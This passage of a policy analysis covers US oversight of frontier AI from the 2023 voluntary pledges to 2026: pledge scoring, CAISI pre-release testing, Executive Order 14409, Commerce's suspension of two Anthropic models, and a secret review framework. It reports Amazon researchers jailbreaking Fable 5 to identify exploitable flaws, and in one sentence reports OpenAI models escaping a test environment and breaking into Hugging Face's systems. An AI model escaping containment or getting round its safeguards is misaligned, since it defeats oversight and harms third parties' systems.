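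The items on model weights matched the three practices named in the pledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three items, and Amazon and Google each satisfied one. Of the other eleven companies, only Palantir earned points, and it received them automatically. Only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-threat programme. Meta's score of zero is hard to interpret, because the pledge does not cover published weights such as those of its Llama models.

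The scoring of the bounty pledge was too harsh. The pledge accepts either a new bounty or an expanded existing one, but the researchers scored these as two separate items. Google and Meta, for example, expanded existing programmes and received only half marks. If either counts as keeping the pledge, eight of the sixteen companies kept it.

On information sharing, all sixteen companies earned a point for belonging to the AI Safety Institute's consortium of outside organisations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and they earned it through the August 2024 agreements.

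No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no credit because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact. This was very strict scoring, given that the pledge is one of the most loosely worded in the document.

### What public evidence can miss

A company that kept a pledge without publishing proof scored the same as one that did nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that only the pledge on public reports required companies to publish anything. The problem is worst for weight security, where describing the defences in detail could help a thief. They argue that some disclosure must be possible, because at least one company satisfied each of the three items. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but the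 17% average is weak evidence of how well they protected their models.

The researchers also scored each company's flagship model without establishing whether it was powerful enough for the model-specific pledges to cover it, so a zero on one of those pledges doesn't prove that the company broke it. Microsoft's flagship, for example, was Phi-4, a fairly small model.

The method can also make companies look better than they were. It relies on their own unaudited descriptions and gives credit for work that the pledges did not cause. Meta earned two points for a climate research partnership and an AI course that it had documented in 2022, and Salesforce earned one for joining a child-safety task force, based on a 2019 source. These activities may well have continued after the companies signed, but they are not evidence that signing changed anything. A company that already ran a red team and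 did nothing new could outscore one that started from nothing and made real progress.

The scores are therefore best read as showing how much public evidence each company had provided that its practices matched the pledges. They are a better guide to that evidence than the companies' own assurances. The three companies that clearly reaffirmed the pledges to FedScoop all scored 50% or less, while Anthropic and Microsoft, which declined to comment, were among the top four.

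The companies could have made the researchers' job much easier by reporting their own progress. In December 2024, Amazon's press office received an email asking for a statement on the company's progress and replied that it was still waiting for information, according to correspondence published by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing, companies should report what they have done on each pledge, including whether they changed their behaviour. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each one.

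The study appeared in August 2025, but its evidence stops three weeks before Trump revoked the executive order, so it can't show whether companies became less open once the reporting duties were gone. It also doesn't cover any model released since. A search found no later scoring of the sixteen companies against the pledges.

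## 2026: voluntary testing under the Trump administration

On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, CAISI would examine the models' capabilities and national security risks in classified environments. It would also study versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone could do with the model after getting past them. A released chatbot usually refuses to help with a cyberattack, so testing that version mostly measures how well it refuses.

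The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025. The institute went through significant changes early in Trump's term and, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, was expected to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI. But it kept testing models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Chris Fall had just become director after his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job within four days.

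Nextgov/FCW wrote that the three companies' agreements built on earlier voluntary ones and that the parties had renegotiated them to support Trump's AI Action Plan, but the renegotiation seems to have involved different companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the three agreements as new. The older ones were the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which a spokesperson quoted by Axios called "ongoing" under updated memorandums of understanding.

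Government testers therefore had agreements with five developers, up from two in 2024. All but xAI had signed the 2023 pledges, which let each company choose its own outside testers. Taking part was still voluntary. The only outside comment in Nextgov/FCW's article came from the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, which welcomed the agreements and called CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work.

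Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of the agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A person familiar with the matter later told Axios that CAISI had been instructed to take it down while the White House worked out an executive order on AI.

### Executive Order 14409

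Trump signed that order on June 2, after the White House had postponed the signing in May amid industry concerns about overregulation. The order allowed the government up to 30 days with a model before its release, down from 90 in an earlier outline that Nextgov/FCW (2026) had seen. The reporting on that outline was the outlet's most useful coverage of the order, because the final text alone does not show how far the administration had moved towards the industry's position. Nextgov/FCW also reported in May that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence, might get a role in the testing.

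The main reason for the order was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA.

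The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a company ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The company can then work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

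The 30 days come before the release to those partners. Nextgov/FCW's June report made this unclear by describing 30 days of "pre-public access". If a company planned to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, about 60 days before the public release.

The 2023 red-teaming pledge covered several kinds of risk, but the new order's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen but mediocre at hacking might never qualify. The pledges and President Biden's 2023 order set out their scope in public, whereas under Trump's order a company near the threshold has to ask whether its model qualifies.

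In the order, Trump argues that "overly burdensome regulation" would stifle the innovation that keeps the United States ahead, and that advanced AI also creates security problems that government and industry should handle together. A voluntary review fits both aims because officials can examine a dangerous model early but cannot delay every release. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, but this limit applies only to that section, and the government has other powers.

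CAISI does not appear in the order, though Nextgov/FCW noted that the final version added NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which the first draft had left out. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer now at the security company HackerOne, said in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that people would ask whether the government was reducing CAISI's role or redefining it. A White House spokesperson replied that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

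### Commerce takes two models off the market

On June 12, ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory directive for Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the safeguarded version for wider use, while Mythos 5 was for vetted organisations and had some cybersecurity safeguards removed. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

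Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) covered the end of the standoff. The government's concern about Fable 5 came from a report by Amazon, whose researchers claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify exploitable software flaws. Anthropic replied that this had not given ordinary users the more sensitive capabilities reserved for Mythos. On June 26, the administration let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

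Nextgov/FCW wrote that Anthropic had agreed to steps to limit abuse of Fable 5's cyber capabilities. Anthropic said it had trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported workaround more than 99% of the time. It was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. The article does not specify which of these steps the government had required. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) adds that Anthropic agreed to expand its cooperation with the government.

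Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risks of a technology reaching people or uses that export controls are meant to keep it from, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A department spokesman had told reporters that the work with Anthropic kept America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security", according to Fortune (2026). There is a reasonable case for acting quickly when a widely available model may help people break into computers, but the controls also hindered defenders. Nextgov/FCW reported that the NSA was using the latest Mythos model and lost access, and it quoted a security executive who said the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code".

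Anthropic had not been punished for refusing a test, since it had an agreement with CAISI at the time. But the episode changed what "voluntary" meant for other developers. A company that declined to sign in 2023 risked little more than bad publicity, but by the summer of 2026 it also had to consider that the government could remove a model from the market within hours. On June 26, after conversations with officials, OpenAI said it would initially limit three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners. Nextgov/FCW linked the limited release to the lack of clarity around the Anthropic directive and noted that OpenAI did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

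The courts may limit some forms of government pressure. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company called retaliation for refusing to relax limits on military uses of its models. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Nextgov/FCW, August 28) that a federal judge in California agreed the label was "unlawful retaliation". The ruling concerned the Pentagon's label, so it did not settle when Commerce may restrict a model.

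### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline and presented it to companies at a staff-level meeting on August 4. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The administration did not plan to publish the document. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that attendees could not photograph or scan it, so they were working largely from memory.

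Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mainly from unnamed sources. They told Axios, for its August article *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security storage with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from various parts of the administration would review them, and companies should submit models as close to their final form as possible. This last point partly answers GovAI's 2023 question about which version testers would see.

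The framework excludes open models, which had particularly worried Senator Mark Warner and researchers at the Center for a New American Security in 2023. It also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that unreleased models cause. That gap was obvious after July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), smaller and open-source developers complained that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules and that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Exclusion could also help these developers, since they face fewer regulatory obstacles while they catch up, but a company that has never seen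 the framework cannot work out which effect is larger. Before the meeting, Semafor similarly wrote that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about opting in.

Other critics disagreed about what was wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook only technology companies can read does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, feared too much regulation and described a "de facto licensing regime" agreed in private. Neither side could show that its reading was right because the text was secret.

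A White House official told Axios that talks with industry about next steps were under way and extended well beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On publication, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The executive order does not require publication, and secrecy about the benchmarks is easy to defend, because published tests could reveal which hacking techniques worry the government most. That reasoning is harder to apply to rules on who reviews a model and how a company can object to a decision.

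Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them. On October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the government's grounds: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential commercial information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice.

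The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government's index lists 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, identifying partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. These give some support to Protect Democracy's claim about customers, though they don't show that the government was deciding which companies could release models. The earliest is from June 25, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework setting the rules for doing so was finished. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of early November.

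The 2023 pledges were weak, but anyone could compare a company's behaviour with the text, as Wang and colleagues did item by item. People outside the process cannot do this with the 2026 framework. The main pressure on companies to take part is informal. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

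### Warner's second round of letters

On the day of the White House meeting, Warner and four other Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, wrote to senior officials about the government's handling of frontier models. The senators accept that the administration may have had real security concerns about Anthropic's models, but they object to case-by-case restrictions based on standards that aren't public (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

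They asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. Several go to the heart of how the scheme works:

- what standards decide that a model is risky enough to restrict, and under what legal authority
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- how a company can see the evidence, respond to it and appeal
- how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability
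- what authority they have for changes they request informally while an export control is a possibility

The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic suspension, and that the company that OpenAI's models had broken into had to use a Chinese model to respond to the breach because American ones refused to help. Neither example is strong evidence, because a share price reflects investors' expectations and the refusals came from the American models' own safeguards. The senators suggest that developers had made those safeguards too strict out of fear of the government, but offer no evidence. Their more basic point, that a business will hesitate to depend on a product that can be withdrawn without warning, does not depend on either example.

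Warner, who in 2023 had asked companies to promise more, was now asking the government to explain and limit its own power. He and his colleagues also wanted Congress to put a public framework into law, and senators were already negotiating one. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care that AI companies could not decline, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

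### The AI czar and a proposal for disclosure

In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy at the White House. Nextgov/FCW's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that a task force under Clayton would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its deadline is around the end of January 2027. According to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the task force's purpose was to keep the country ahead in superintelligence and put the interests of the American people first.

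The other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, according to GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. Ferguson links the task force to existing law, because the FTC could treat a company's broken safety promise as deception. Clayton's appointment, like the NSA's role in the June order, keeps the work close to the intelligence agencies. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, had argued in August that the work "belongs in a civilian agency". Some of the people Nextgov/FCW interviewed about the appointment were hopeful, including a former Trump official who thought the czar might work with Congress on "some governance, some laws".

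On October 26, Nextgov/FCW reported exclusively on an ARI proposal that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) presented it as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in model development while Clayton's task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The proposal has no force unless lawmakers or officials adopt it, but it covers development before release, which the earlier schemes largely miss. The 2023 reporting pledge applies when a company releases a significant new model, and the 30-day review is timed to precede a planned release to partners. A company could therefore use an unreleased model for months to help build its successor without triggering the pledge or the review.
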